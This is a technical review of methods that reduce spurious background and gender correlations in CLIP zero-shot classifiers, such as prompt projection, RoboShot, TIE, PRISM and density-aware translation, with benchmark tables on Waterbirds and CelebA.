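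For a single pair whose embeddings differ by a length of 0.5, s is 0.25. With λ = 1,000, the multiplier is 1/251, and the difference shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.002. A direction with s = 0.001 is halved, and directions in which the pairs do not differ are unchanged. P₀ then removes the spurious prompts as before. With λ = 0, the method is the plain projection. As λ grows, the shrinking step approaches a second complete projection that removes every difference within the pairs.

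The edit changes only a few dimensions of the embedding space. The Waterbirds pairs come from five prompts per class, so their differences span at most eight directions. The eight spurious prompts add at most eight more, so the method changes at most 16 of the ResNet-50's 1,024 dimensions. CelebA has six spurious prompts and two pairs, so the method changes at most eight dimensions.

The same shrinking factor also solves a problem that is easier to picture. Starting from a class embedding z₀, find a nearby z that is equally similar to both prompts in each pair:

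minimise ‖z − z₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ (z · z_i − z · z_j)²

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" should be as similar to "a photo of a male doctor" as to "a photo of a female doctor". Applying P₀ to the solution gives exactly P*z₀. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar with word embeddings in 2016, but they moved the paired words, whereas Chuang and colleagues move the class prompt.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

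The table gives worst-group and then average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6 / 77.3 | 48.1 / 83.6 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 61.4 / 86.4 (uncertain) | 68.8 / 84.5 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9 / 82.3 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 87.0 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

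The plain-projection results for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds and the ResNet-50 on CelebA have the same worst-group and average accuracy. The CelebA result appears again in Chuang and colleagues' ablation, so the Waterbirds one is more likely to be a copying error. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) lists 45.3% worst-group and 86.4% average accuracy for plain projection with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, but 45.3% is also the zero-shot score, so that figure could be a copying error too. Dehdashtian and colleagues reprint the calibrated results unchanged but leave out plain projection. It is therefore unclear whether plain projection improved ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds at all.

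On CelebA with the ResNet-50, plain projection lowers worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points and raises average accuracy by 4.1 points. This could happen if the edited classifier labels fewer people blond. About 85% of the people are not blond, so average accuracy would rise even though the classifier would miss more of the blond men. Plain projection also makes ViT-L/14's image searches on FairFace more skewed by gender.

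Calibration raises worst-group accuracy in all four rows, but by much more on Waterbirds (34.4 and 23.5 points) than on CelebA (6.3 and 3.3). With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, it reaches 68.8%, close to the 65.9% of Zhang and Ré's ordinary linear probe and well below the 86.9% of their contrastive adapter.

### Ablations and the choice of weight

Chuang and colleagues tested parts of the method separately with the ResNet-50. Each cell again gives worst-group and then average accuracy.

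| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Projection only | 48.1 / 83.6 | 61.4 / 86.4 |
| Calibration only (P₀ = I) | 55.6 / 81.6 | 81.6 / 84.7 |
| Both, pairs without class names | 57.5 / 81.4 | 52.8 / 85.2 |
| Both, λ = 200 | 71.8 / 80.8 | 80.7 / 83.9 |
| Both, λ = 1,000 | 74.0 / 78.7 | 82.2 / 84.4 |

On CelebA, calibration alone does nearly as well as the full method. On Waterbirds, projection alone gains 8.5 points over zero-shot classification and calibration alone gains 16.0, but together they gain 34.4. Chuang and colleagues suggest that gender is easy to describe in prompts but backgrounds are harder, so calibration on Waterbirds needs the projection as a good starting point.

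The pairs need to name the classes as well as the spurious feature. With pairs that name only the spurious feature, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", worst-group accuracy on CelebA drops to 52.8%, 23 points below the unedited classifier. Plain projection, whose prompts also describe gender without mentioning hair, lowers it too. The text encoder may represent the difference between a blond man and a blond woman in a somewhat different direction from the difference between a man and a woman. Whatever the reason, a calibrated matrix is specific to its task, and a new set of classes needs new pairs even if the spurious feature is still gender.

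The weight λ matters much less. Raising it from 200 to 1,000 adds 2.2 points to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA, but lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.1 points. For the pair that differs by 0.5, the shrinkage formula with λ = 200 already multiplies the difference by 1/51, so a larger λ has little left to remove.

### What the method needs instead of data

Chuang and colleagues describe their method as needing no data, labels or training, which is true of the calculation because it uses only text embeddings. But someone has to know what the shortcut is, describe it, write suitable pairs and choose λ. The trained methods in Zhang and Ré's comparison don't need a description of the shortcut, because they use CLIP's mistakes to find the difficult images.

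Some of these choices also relied on labelled images. Chuang and colleagues set λ to 1,000 after comparing worst-group accuracies, which requires group labels, but this gave them little advantage because λ has a small effect. They also report that two pairs were enough for CelebA, which a user without labelled images could not have known. The choice of prompts can matter far more, as the difference between general and specific scene descriptions shows.

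Molahasani and colleagues object that fixed prompts cannot deal with biases nobody anticipated. They have a language model propose spurious features from the class names and write scene descriptions, from which their main method, PRISM, learns a projection. No person has to name the spurious features, but the result depends heavily on the language model. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 58.9% with Llama 3.2 to 84.0% with GPT-4o, and with two of the five language models tested it was below the zero-shot classifier's 72.8%.

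### Text directions and image directions

The method leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so they still contain the background, and any other classifier trained on them can still use it. For the zero-shot classifier itself, editing only the text is less of a limitation than it seems. P₀ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so for an image embedding û and a class embedding v,

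û · (P₀v) = (P₀û) · (P₀v)

Projecting the images as well would therefore leave every score unchanged. *PRISM* includes a simpler method, PRISM-mini, that applies P₀ to both images and text and reaches 69.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. PRISM-mini's advantage over plain projection must come from its prompts or from scaling the embeddings differently.

The method's success depends more on whether the background direction found in text matches the one in image embeddings. CLIP's training doesn't make the text and image encoders represent every feature the same way. The experiments with background pictures suggest that the directions differ, since removing the embedding of the actual picture worked better than removing the embedding of any description of it.

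Molahasani and colleagues compared the biases of text and images by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places as if they were images, and concluded that the biases are similar. Worst-group accuracy was low for both, at 33.1% for descriptions and 38.3% for images, but the worst groups were different. In the group where CLIP classified 33.1% of the descriptions correctly, it classified 87.6% of the images correctly. A correction based on text could therefore be too strong for some groups of images and too weak for others.

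Chuang and colleagues found a related problem when they applied calibration to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. Making "a photo of a doctor" equally similar to the male and female versions still produced biased images, because the generator had its own biases. They had to shift the prompt towards "female" to compensate, and chose the size of the shift by checking the generated images.

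### Tests by other groups

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, tested the calibrated projection on five datasets. Yeo and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds with three OpenCLIP encoders, and their results are in the last three rows of the table. The other rows are from Lu and colleagues. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, and FMoW is the satellite-image dataset.

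| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 / 68.5 | 55.0 / 69.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 58.6 / 86.3 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 80.6 | 64.8 / 84.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 / 84.3 | 77.9 / 82.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.7 / 81.6 | 69.1 / 76.5 |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 / 61.8 | 44.8 / 51.7 |
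| ISIC skin lesions, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 / 70.2 | 21.4 / 72.5 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 / 26.0 | 19.5 / 26.1 |
| Waterbirds, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.7 / 72.1 | 68.1 / 73.3 |
| Waterbirds, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 73.3 / 78.6 |
| Waterbirds, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 50.3 / 69.5 | 18.1 / 41.9 |

The large gains on Waterbirds hold up for five of the six encoders. The smaller gains on CelebA are less reliable. Lu and colleagues found a gain only with ViT-L/14, and they found a slight drop with the ResNet-50, for which the original gain was 6.3 points.

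*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same results as Lu and colleagues, but gives 60.84% instead of 64.80% for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Both papers report an average of 84.47% and a gap of 19.67 points, and subtracting the gap from the average gives 64.80%.

The calibrated projection failed more seriously on ISIC, where colored patches often appear beside benign skin lesions, and halved worst-group accuracy. Lu and colleagues attribute such failures to editing text embeddings without regard to the images, which can misalign the two. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues raise the same concern. The prompts may also be a cause, because Lu and colleagues used tools such as ChatGPT to write the spurious prompts for datasets that a method's original paper had not covered.

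The largest drop is with OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 on Waterbirds, from 50.3% to 18.1%. Average accuracy falls to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. Yeo and colleagues suggest that calibrated projection underperforms because it is hard to equalise prompts across many classes and spurious features at once. That may apply to CounterAnimal, their benchmark with many classes, but Waterbirds has only two. The method can also work with this encoder, since calibration reduced the encoder's gender bias in classifying occupations.

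The paper's appendix suggests that overcorrection is a more likely explanation. It describes the calibrated projection as helping with birds on unusual backgrounds but hurting performance on birds on their usual ones. Before the edit, ViT-H/14 got at least 50.3% right in every group. If the edit improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds, which make up half of the test set, accuracy on usual backgrounds would have to be below 34% for the average over the test images to be 41.9%. The classifier would then be treating water as evidence against a waterbird, as in the two-dimensional example with the direction (0.28, 0.96).

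Yeo and colleagues also write that they derived the projection matrix from the validation set, although the formula uses only prompts. They may mean that they used the validation set to choose the prompts or λ, but if so, the validation images did not prevent the failure. Average accuracy also fell, so even a small test set with class labels would have revealed the failure, but someone using the method without labelled images would have had no warning.

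## Correcting image embeddings with language-described features

A zero-shot classifier's score depends on both the image embedding and the class prompt, so anyone who can describe a spurious feature in words can correct either one. Chuang and colleagues use projections to edit the prompts. Several later methods edit the image embedding, either by removing a direction from it (projection) or by moving it a fixed distance (translation).

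### When editing the image makes a difference

As with plain projection, applying any fixed matrix M to every image embedding gives the same scores as applying Mᵀ to the class prompt embeddings instead. An image-side correction differs from a prompt-side one only if it treats some images differently from others, for example by moving the embeddings of lake photographs in one direction and those of forest photographs in another.

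*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find background directions, then removes them from image embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few components from a large set. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, editing every image gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, while editing only the images whose zero-shot label looked doubtful gave 69.2%. With ViT-B/32, the difference was much smaller, at 50.3% and 52.8%.

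The two-dimensional example from text projection also shows how projection and translation differ. The waterbird prompt is again (0.6, 0.8) and the landbird prompt is its opposite, so an image is classified as a waterbird when its similarity to the waterbird prompt is positive. The water direction estimated from text is slightly tilted, v = (0.28, 0.96). Projection subtracts (û · v)v from each image embedding. Translation replaces û · v with its average over all images with the same background, which is 0.768 for water and −0.768 for land, so it subtracts the same vector from each of those images.

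| Image | Embedding | Unedited score | After projection | After translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Landbird on water | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| Waterbird on land | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Landbird on land | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.00 | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Both corrections classify all four images correctly. The two birds on water start 0.72 apart, and translation preserves that difference because it moves them equally. Projection shrinks it to 0.41 because the tilted direction it removes includes some information about the bird. Translation, however, requires knowing the background. If someone mistook the landbird's lake for land, the embedding would move the wrong way and the score would rise from 0.28 to 1.00.

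### RoboShot

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, proposed RoboShot, which gets its descriptions from a language model:

1. Ask the language model for spurious differences between the classes. For Waterbirds, it might answer "water background" and "land background".
2. Embed both phrases with CLIP's text encoder, subtract one embedding from the other and scale the result to length one. This is a harmful direction.
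3. Ask for true differences in the same way, such as "short beak" and "long beak", to get helpful directions.
4. Turn each set into perpendicular directions.
5. Remove the image embedding's component along every harmful direction.
6. Add its component along every helpful direction to the embedding again, which doubles it.
7. Compare the result with the unchanged class prompts.

Subtracting one phrase's embedding from the other's cancels much of what the phrases share, such as the form of the wording. Steps 5 and 6 apply the same linear operation to every image embedding, so a fixed edit to the class prompt embeddings could produce the same predictions as RoboShot.

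The theory assumes that an embedding is a weighted sum of perpendicular concepts, each of them harmful, helpful or neutral. Each direction obtained from the language model has a constant weight γ on its intended concept and random weights with standard deviation σ on all the others. With k concepts, the bound on how much of a harmful concept survives includes the term

(k − 1) σ²/γ² × the original amount

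If the noise is a tenth of the intended weight and there are 100 concepts, this term is 99% of the original amount, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The term approaches zero only when the descriptions are very precise.

The table gives worst-group and then average accuracy in per cent. ALIGN and AltCLIP are models similar to CLIP.

| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | RoboShot |
|---|---|---|
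| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.9 / 80.7 | 54.4 / 82.0 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.3 / 88.7 | 45.2 / 79.9 |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3 / 72.0 | 41.0 / 50.9 |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 35.8 / 90.1 | 54.8 / 78.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 72.7 / 80.1 | 80.5 / 84.8 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 74.3 / 80.6 | 82.6 / 85.5 |
| CelebA, ALIGN | 77.2 / 81.8 | 83.4 / 86.3 |
| CelebA, AltCLIP | 79.7 / 82.3 | 77.2 / 86.0 |

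RoboShot raises worst-group accuracy for both CLIP encoders but lowers it for ALIGN on Waterbirds and for AltCLIP on CelebA. Across the 25 combinations of dataset and model in the main tables, which include text datasets, worst-group accuracy rises by an average of 6.4 points over plain zero-shot classification. The abstract reports an average gain of 15.98%, measured against several baselines. Overall accuracy on Waterbirds falls by about 9 points with ViT-L/14 and 21 with ALIGN, more than the "trivial" loss reported in the abstract.

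Most of the benefit comes from removing harmful directions. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, removal alone reaches 50.4%, amplification alone 30.2% and both together 54.4%. On CelebA, amplification slightly lowers the scores of both CLIP encoders.

The results above used ChatGPT. Adila and colleagues also tried Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA on four image datasets with ViT-B/32, and concluded that weaker language models still improve on the zero-shot baseline. Their table only partly supports this, since worst-group accuracy rose in six of the twelve cases, fell in five and stayed the same in one. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 32.4% and 39.9% with these three models, compared with 54.4% with ChatGPT.

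A variant of RoboShot called label-free adaptation uses unlabelled training images to learn a matrix Π that transforms each image embedding x. Its loss is the average dot product of Πx with the harmful directions minus the average with the helpful ones. This loss is linear in Π and has no minimum, so training needs another stopping rule. Adila and colleagues chose the model that did best on labelled validation images, using as few as 100. The variant added about three points to RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on CelebA and almost nothing on Waterbirds.

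### TIE and TIE*

Lu and colleagues translate image embeddings instead of projecting them. Their method, TIE, embeds a prompt for each value a of the spurious feature, such as "a photo with a water background", and scales the result to length one to get v_a. It then replaces the embedding h of every image with that value by

h − λ_a v_a, where λ_a = the average of h · v_a over images with value a

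TIE uses the true label of each image's spurious feature. A second version, TIE*, predicts that label by zero-shot classification, choosing the spurious-feature prompt most similar to the image.

For two classes, this is the same as giving each background its own decision threshold. If d is the waterbird prompt minus the landbird prompt, TIE answers "waterbird" when

h · d > λ_a (v_a · d)

The original classifier uses a threshold of zero for every image. Among images that share a background, TIE can only move this threshold, so it cannot change how the classifier ranks them.

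The theoretical argument uses a simple model of the embeddings in which one coordinate is normally distributed around a = ±1 for the background, another around y = ±1 for the class, and the rest are noise. Lu and colleagues look for the shift, chosen separately for each background, that maximises the sum of the group accuracies. The solution subtracts the average background coordinate, which places the threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores on that background. If the two classes' scores are equally spread out, this also makes their accuracies equal.

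Lu and colleagues take this result to mean that the best shift lies along the spurious direction. But their proof uses the fact that accuracy depends only on the shift's component along the classifier's weights. Many other shifts have the same component and would work equally well.

They also use the model to compare translation with projection. Let the text-derived spurious direction be (1, α) and the classifier's weights be (1, β), where the first coordinate is background and the second is class. A larger α means that more class information has leaked into the spurious direction. With unit variances and α smaller than β, the model gives these worst-group accuracies:

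projection: Φ( (1 − α) / √(1 + α²) )

translation: Φ( [β − α(β − α)/(1 + α²)] / √(1 + β²) )

With β = 1, the unedited classifier scores 50%. If the direction is exact (α = 0), projection raises this to 84% and translation to 76%, because translation leaves the random variation in the background coordinate. At α = 0.5, projection falls to 67% and translation to only 71%. The paper's formulas differ from these, and at α = 0 its projection formula approaches 100% as β grows, although the class coordinate alone allows at most 84%. The paper's conclusion that translation is less sensitive to an inaccurate direction still holds in these examples. The comparison omits RoboShot's amplification step.

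The next table gives the worst-group accuracies that Lu and colleagues report.

| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | RoboShot | TIE* | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 71.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 45.2 | 61.6 | 78.8 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 26.6 | 34.1 | 53.0 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 84.6 |
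| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 53.3 | 61.1 | 65.9 |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 20.2 |

The RoboShot column calls for caution because its results and the TIE results probably come from different set-ups. The column's four Vision Transformer scores on Waterbirds and CelebA match those of Adila and colleagues to the decimal, although the zero-shot baselines in the two papers differ by as much as 13 points. Yalavarthi and colleagues, whose zero-shot scores equal Lu and colleagues', describe their ViT-L/14 as a model trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of web images and captions. Results labelled "ViT-L/14" may therefore come from different weights.

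TIE* does nearly as well as TIE on CelebA, where gender is easy to recognise. On Waterbirds, it scores 10 to 19 points lower than TIE because it has to infer the background, and with the ResNet-50 it scores slightly below the zero-shot classifier. Lu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise backgrounds from labelled training images. Using 1,000 images brought the ViT-B/32 classifier close to TIE's score with true labels, and worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the accuracy of the background labels.

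With the ResNet-50, even using true labels gives only 53.0%, compared with 64.8% for calibrated projection of the prompts in the same paper. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text-derived direction does not match the background direction in this encoder's image embeddings.

TIE*'s score also depends on how the spurious prompts are worded. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, it scored 56.1% when the prompts contained only the feature's name and 67.6% when they began "A photo with a spurious feature". Calibrated projection, a text-only edit, scored 64.1% and 67.1% with the same wordings, so whether TIE* beats it depends on the prompt. TIE stayed near 70% throughout, because it doesn't use the prompts to decide which background an image has.

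The scale λ_a is a further approximation. In the theory, both classes count equally in the average, but computing this would require class labels. Lu and colleagues justify using an ordinary average with a test that found no significant difference between the classes (p = 0.78 and 0.40), but a non-significant result doesn't show that the averages are equal. Their second check is more convincing. They varied the scale directly and found that the estimated value gave close to the best worst-group accuracy.

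### PRISM

Molahasani and colleagues return to projection with PRISM, which learns a matrix P from CLIP's embeddings of sentences written by a language model. Each sentence combines a class with a spurious feature, such as a waterbird in a forest. If t is the projected embedding of one sentence and t′ that of another, the loss, up to constant weights, is

Σ (1 − t · t′) over pairs with the same class and different features

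\+ Σ max(0, t · t′ − m) over pairs with different classes and the same feature

The first sum pulls the embedding of a sentence about a waterbird in a forest towards that of a waterbird on a lake. The second pushes it away from that of a landbird in a forest until their similarity falls to the margin m. With m = 0.6, two waterbird sentences with a similarity of 0.8 add 0.2 to the loss, and a waterbird sentence and a landbird sentence with the same forest background and a similarity of 0.9 add 0.3. Without the second sum, P could easily reduce the first by making all the sentence embeddings alike.

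At test time, PRISM applies P to both the image and the class prompts. Since P is the same for every image, editing the prompts alone could again produce the same predictions. PRISM differs from Chuang and colleagues' methods in how it finds P.

With ViT-L/14, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 84.0% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose to 93.6% on Waterbirds and fell slightly to 86.9% on CelebA. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.3% to 70.2% on Waterbirds and from 75.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is below the 74.0% that Chuang and colleagues reached with calibrated projection. PRISM-mini, the plain-projection version, lowered ResNet-50's score on CelebA to 70.3%.

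PRISM learns P from text alone, but its settings may have been chosen using labelled images. Molahasani and colleagues report that m = 0.6 gave the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, a comparison that requires group labels. They also found that too many or too few scene descriptions hurt performance, and they used a learning rate ten times higher on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Someone applying PRISM to a new task without labelled images would have to guess these values.

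### Density-aware translation

CLIP's image embeddings form a stretched cloud, with common kinds of images nearer the centre and rarer ones further out. Cosine similarity to a prompt does not account for this shape. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues adjusted distances for the spread of each group and found that landbirds on water were closer to the waterbird prompt than waterbirds on land were. Their density-aware translation (DAT) corrects the similarity scores by rescaling them according to whether an image lies among known examples of each group. Despite its name, DAT does not move the embeddings.

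1. For each group, choose n reference images whose average embedding is close to the group's average.
2. For a test image z, find its k nearest neighbours in each reference set.
3. Divide the distance from z to its k-th neighbour by the same distance measured from each of those neighbours, and average the ratios. The result, D, is large when z lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.
4. Take the image's similarity s to a prompt for the group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and divide it by D^λ.
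5. For each class, also average these corrected scores with the similarity to the plain class prompt.
6. Choose the class with the highest group score or average.

The exponent λ controls how much the reference images affect the score, and on Waterbirds it is 10. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.24 to one group prompt with D = 1.0, and 0.26 to another with D = 1.1. The first score stays at 0.24 and the second falls to 0.26/1.1¹⁰, or about 0.10. With λ = 10, a 10% difference in D outweighs any difference in similarity that CLIP's prompts are likely to produce, so the method behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier built from labelled examples.

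The theory models each group with a Kent distribution, which describes an oval cluster on a sphere. Cosine similarity measures a point's distance from the cluster's centre but not the cluster's oval shape, so two points can get the same score when one is much more probable. If log D matches the negative log-probability up to a bounded error, subtracting λ log D restores the missing shape term. The argument assumes that D measures density well, which is hard to guarantee with a few dozen images in a space of several hundred dimensions.

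The DAT* variant uses CLIP to predict the spurious feature of each reference image. The paper's formulas still group these images by class, but the paper describes no step for predicting the class, so DAT* appears to need class labels. The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of earlier methods, including Zhu and colleagues' result for last-layer retraining (DFR) with true group labels.

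| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIE | 78.8 | 53.0 | 84.6 | 75.3 |
| PRISM | 84.2 | 70.2 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| DAT* | 79.8 | 63.7 | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| DAT | 83.3 | 75.1 | 84.9 | 80.8 |
| DFR, true groups | 89.7 | 73.2 | 85.6 | 80.0 |

DAT's reference sets for Waterbirds contain 56 training images per group, which includes every waterbird on land in the training set. The total of 224 images equals the size of a balanced set for DFR. Given similar labels, the two methods perform similarly except with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, where DFR is ahead by about six points, though the encoders' weights may differ. When 15% of the reference images were assigned to the wrong group, DAT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds changed by less than one point with all three encoders.

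DAT does not always help. With ViT-B/32 on CelebA, it scored 78.5%, just below the zero-shot classifier's 78.9%. On FMoW, it raised worst-group accuracy from 18.1% to 27.8%, but DAT* reached only 18.6%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list RoboShot at 69.6% worst-group and 96.1% average accuracy on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50. This must be a copying error, because the 42.45-point gap they list between the two fits only Lu and colleagues' figures of 26.6% and 69.1%.

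### What counts as zero-shot

All these papers call their methods zero-shot, but the methods need different things from the user.

| Method | Who names the spurious feature | Task images used in the correction | Labels on those images | Labels on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Language model | None | None | None |
| RoboShot, label-free adaptation | Language model | Training and validation images | On validation images | None |
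| PRISM | Language model | None | None | None |
| TIE | User | Training images | Spurious feature | Spurious feature |
| TIE* | User | Training images | None | None |
| DAT* | User | Reference images | Class | None |
| DAT | User | Reference images | Class and spurious feature | None |

TIE and TIE* use training images to compute the average λ_a, which can't be computed from a single image. Lu and colleagues correctly describe TIE* as needing no labelled data, but it still needs a collection of unlabelled images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues point out that TIE's public code computes this scale on the training split, and Yalavarthi and colleagues classify both TIE and TIE* as dependent on additional data.

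Hasanebrahimi and colleagues defend calling DAT zero-shot on two grounds. First, they appeal to the standard definition of zero-shot learning, in which a model must classify images from classes it did not see in training. CLIP's encoders never train on the target images, and DAT uses the reference images only to measure the shape of each group, without updating any parameters. Second, they argue that earlier methods also use extra data. They cite TIE's scale and the training and validation images in RoboShot's label-free adaptation, and conclude that comparing DAT with these methods is fair.

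Accepting the first argument would make the term very broad. A nearest-neighbour classifier built from labelled photographs of waterbirds and landbirds doesn't update any parameters either, yet it learns the task from examples. The second argument is stronger against TIE, which uses the true background of every test image, which DAT doesn't need. It is weaker against TIE*, which uses only unlabelled images, and against the basic version of RoboShot, which uses none. Part of DAT's lead over those two methods comes from labels that they don't use.

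*SAGE* (2025), a paper on choosing prompts to reduce spurious bias, defines its zero-shot setting more strictly, as one with no data from the task. RoboShot and PRISM meet that definition if their settings are fixed in advance, but TIE*, DAT and DAT* do not.

Yalavarthi and colleagues also describe their method as needing no additional data, but it does need a batch of unlabelled images, because it compares each image with the others in the dataset to decide which ones to edit. Its autoencoder was also trained on a separate set of about three million captioned images, or on medical images for the medical tasks. Users can download such an autoencoder already trained, as they can CLIP, and don't have to collect or label anything for the task. With ViT-L/14, the version given a description of the spurious feature reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.7% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on CelebA, compared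 with 61.6% and 82.0% for TIE*.

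## Class descriptions written by language models

Language models can write the class prompts, so that CLIP compares a photograph with "puffin, which has a large orange bill" instead of just "puffin". Leaving backgrounds out of the descriptions could then make the classifier ignore them, but only if its predictions depend on the features described. Higher accuracy doesn't prove that they do, because longer or more varied prompts can raise accuracy whatever they describe.

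### Scoring a bird by its features

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, proposed this procedure:

1. Ask GPT-3, a language model, which visual features distinguish a class in a photo.
2. Turn each feature into a prompt that begins with the class name.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt.
4. Average the similarities for each class and choose the class with the highest average.

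If D_c is the list of features for class c, and t̂_cd is the unit-length embedding of the prompt for feature d, the score is

s(c) = (1/|D_c|) Σ_d û · t̂_cd

Take an invented example with a photograph of a puffin pasted onto a forest:

| Prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Puffin, which has a large orange bill | 0.30 |
| Puffin, which has a white belly | 0.28 |
| Puffin, which has orange webbed feet | 0.26 |
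| Toucan, which has a very long bill | 0.26 |
| Toucan, which has a white throat | 0.29 |
| Toucan, which has blue feet | 0.23 |

The puffin average is 0.84/3 = 0.28 and the toucan average is 0.78/3 = 0.26, so the classifier predicts "puffin". Menon and Vondrick present the individual similarities as an explanation of the decision, but every puffin prompt contains the word "puffin", which could account for most of its similarity to the image. They kept the class name in the prompts because many descriptions are relative. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

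Averaging an image's dot products with several description embeddings is the same as taking one dot product with the average embedding. Each class therefore still has a single weight vector, as in ordinary zero-shot classification, and the difference between two classes' vectors can still point towards a background.

Ordinary prompt averaging rescales the average embedding to length one. This method doesn't, so classes with more varied descriptions have shorter averages and score slightly lower. The average of three prompt embeddings has length 0.97 if their pairwise similarities are 0.9, and 0.93 if they are 0.8. An image with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to both averages would score 0.29 for the first class and 0.28 for the second.

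### The accuracy gains of 2022

With ViT-B/32, the descriptions raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0%. On CUB, which supplied the bird images for Waterbirds, accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 52.6%. The baseline prompt was just the class name, which is a weak prompt. When Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) began every prompt with "A photo of a" in *Waffling around for Performance*, ImageNet accuracy was 62.0% without descriptions and 63.1% with them, so the gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.1.

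CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models) describes each class in complete sentences instead of lists. Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *What does a platypus look like?*, asked GPT-3 five questions about each ImageNet class, such as what it looks like, and collected ten answers to each question. One answer was "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." They averaged the embeddings of each class's 50 sentences and rescaled the result. With ViT-L/14, CuPL reached 76.7% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for 80 hand-written templates and 75.0% for Menon and Vondrick's method. Across 15 datasets, CuPL raised mean accuracy from 73.4% to 74.8%.

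Better encoders have since made a much larger difference than better descriptions. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach compared seven models using the same 80 templates in *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024). On CUB, the original CLIP scored 51.5%, while DFN, a 2023 model of the same design, scored 87.3%.

### Random words work about as well

To test whether the meaning of the descriptions mattered, Roth and colleagues replaced them with nonsense. Their method, WaffleCLIP, adds random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m") after the class name and averages 30 such prompts per class. They repeated the experiment with seven random seeds and also tried several ways of rearranging GPT-3's descriptions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent with ViT-B/32.

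| Text after the class name | Eight datasets | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34 | 51.28 |
| GPT-3's features for that class | 58.56 | 52.47 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 | 52.38 |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's features for every class | 58.16 | 52.64 |
| The class's features with their words shuffled | 57.55 | 52.18 |
| Another class's features | 55.03 | 52.52 |

Random text performed as well as the real descriptions on average. With the other two encoders, the real descriptions were ahead by 0.2 points with ViT-L/14 and 0.6 points with the ResNet-50.

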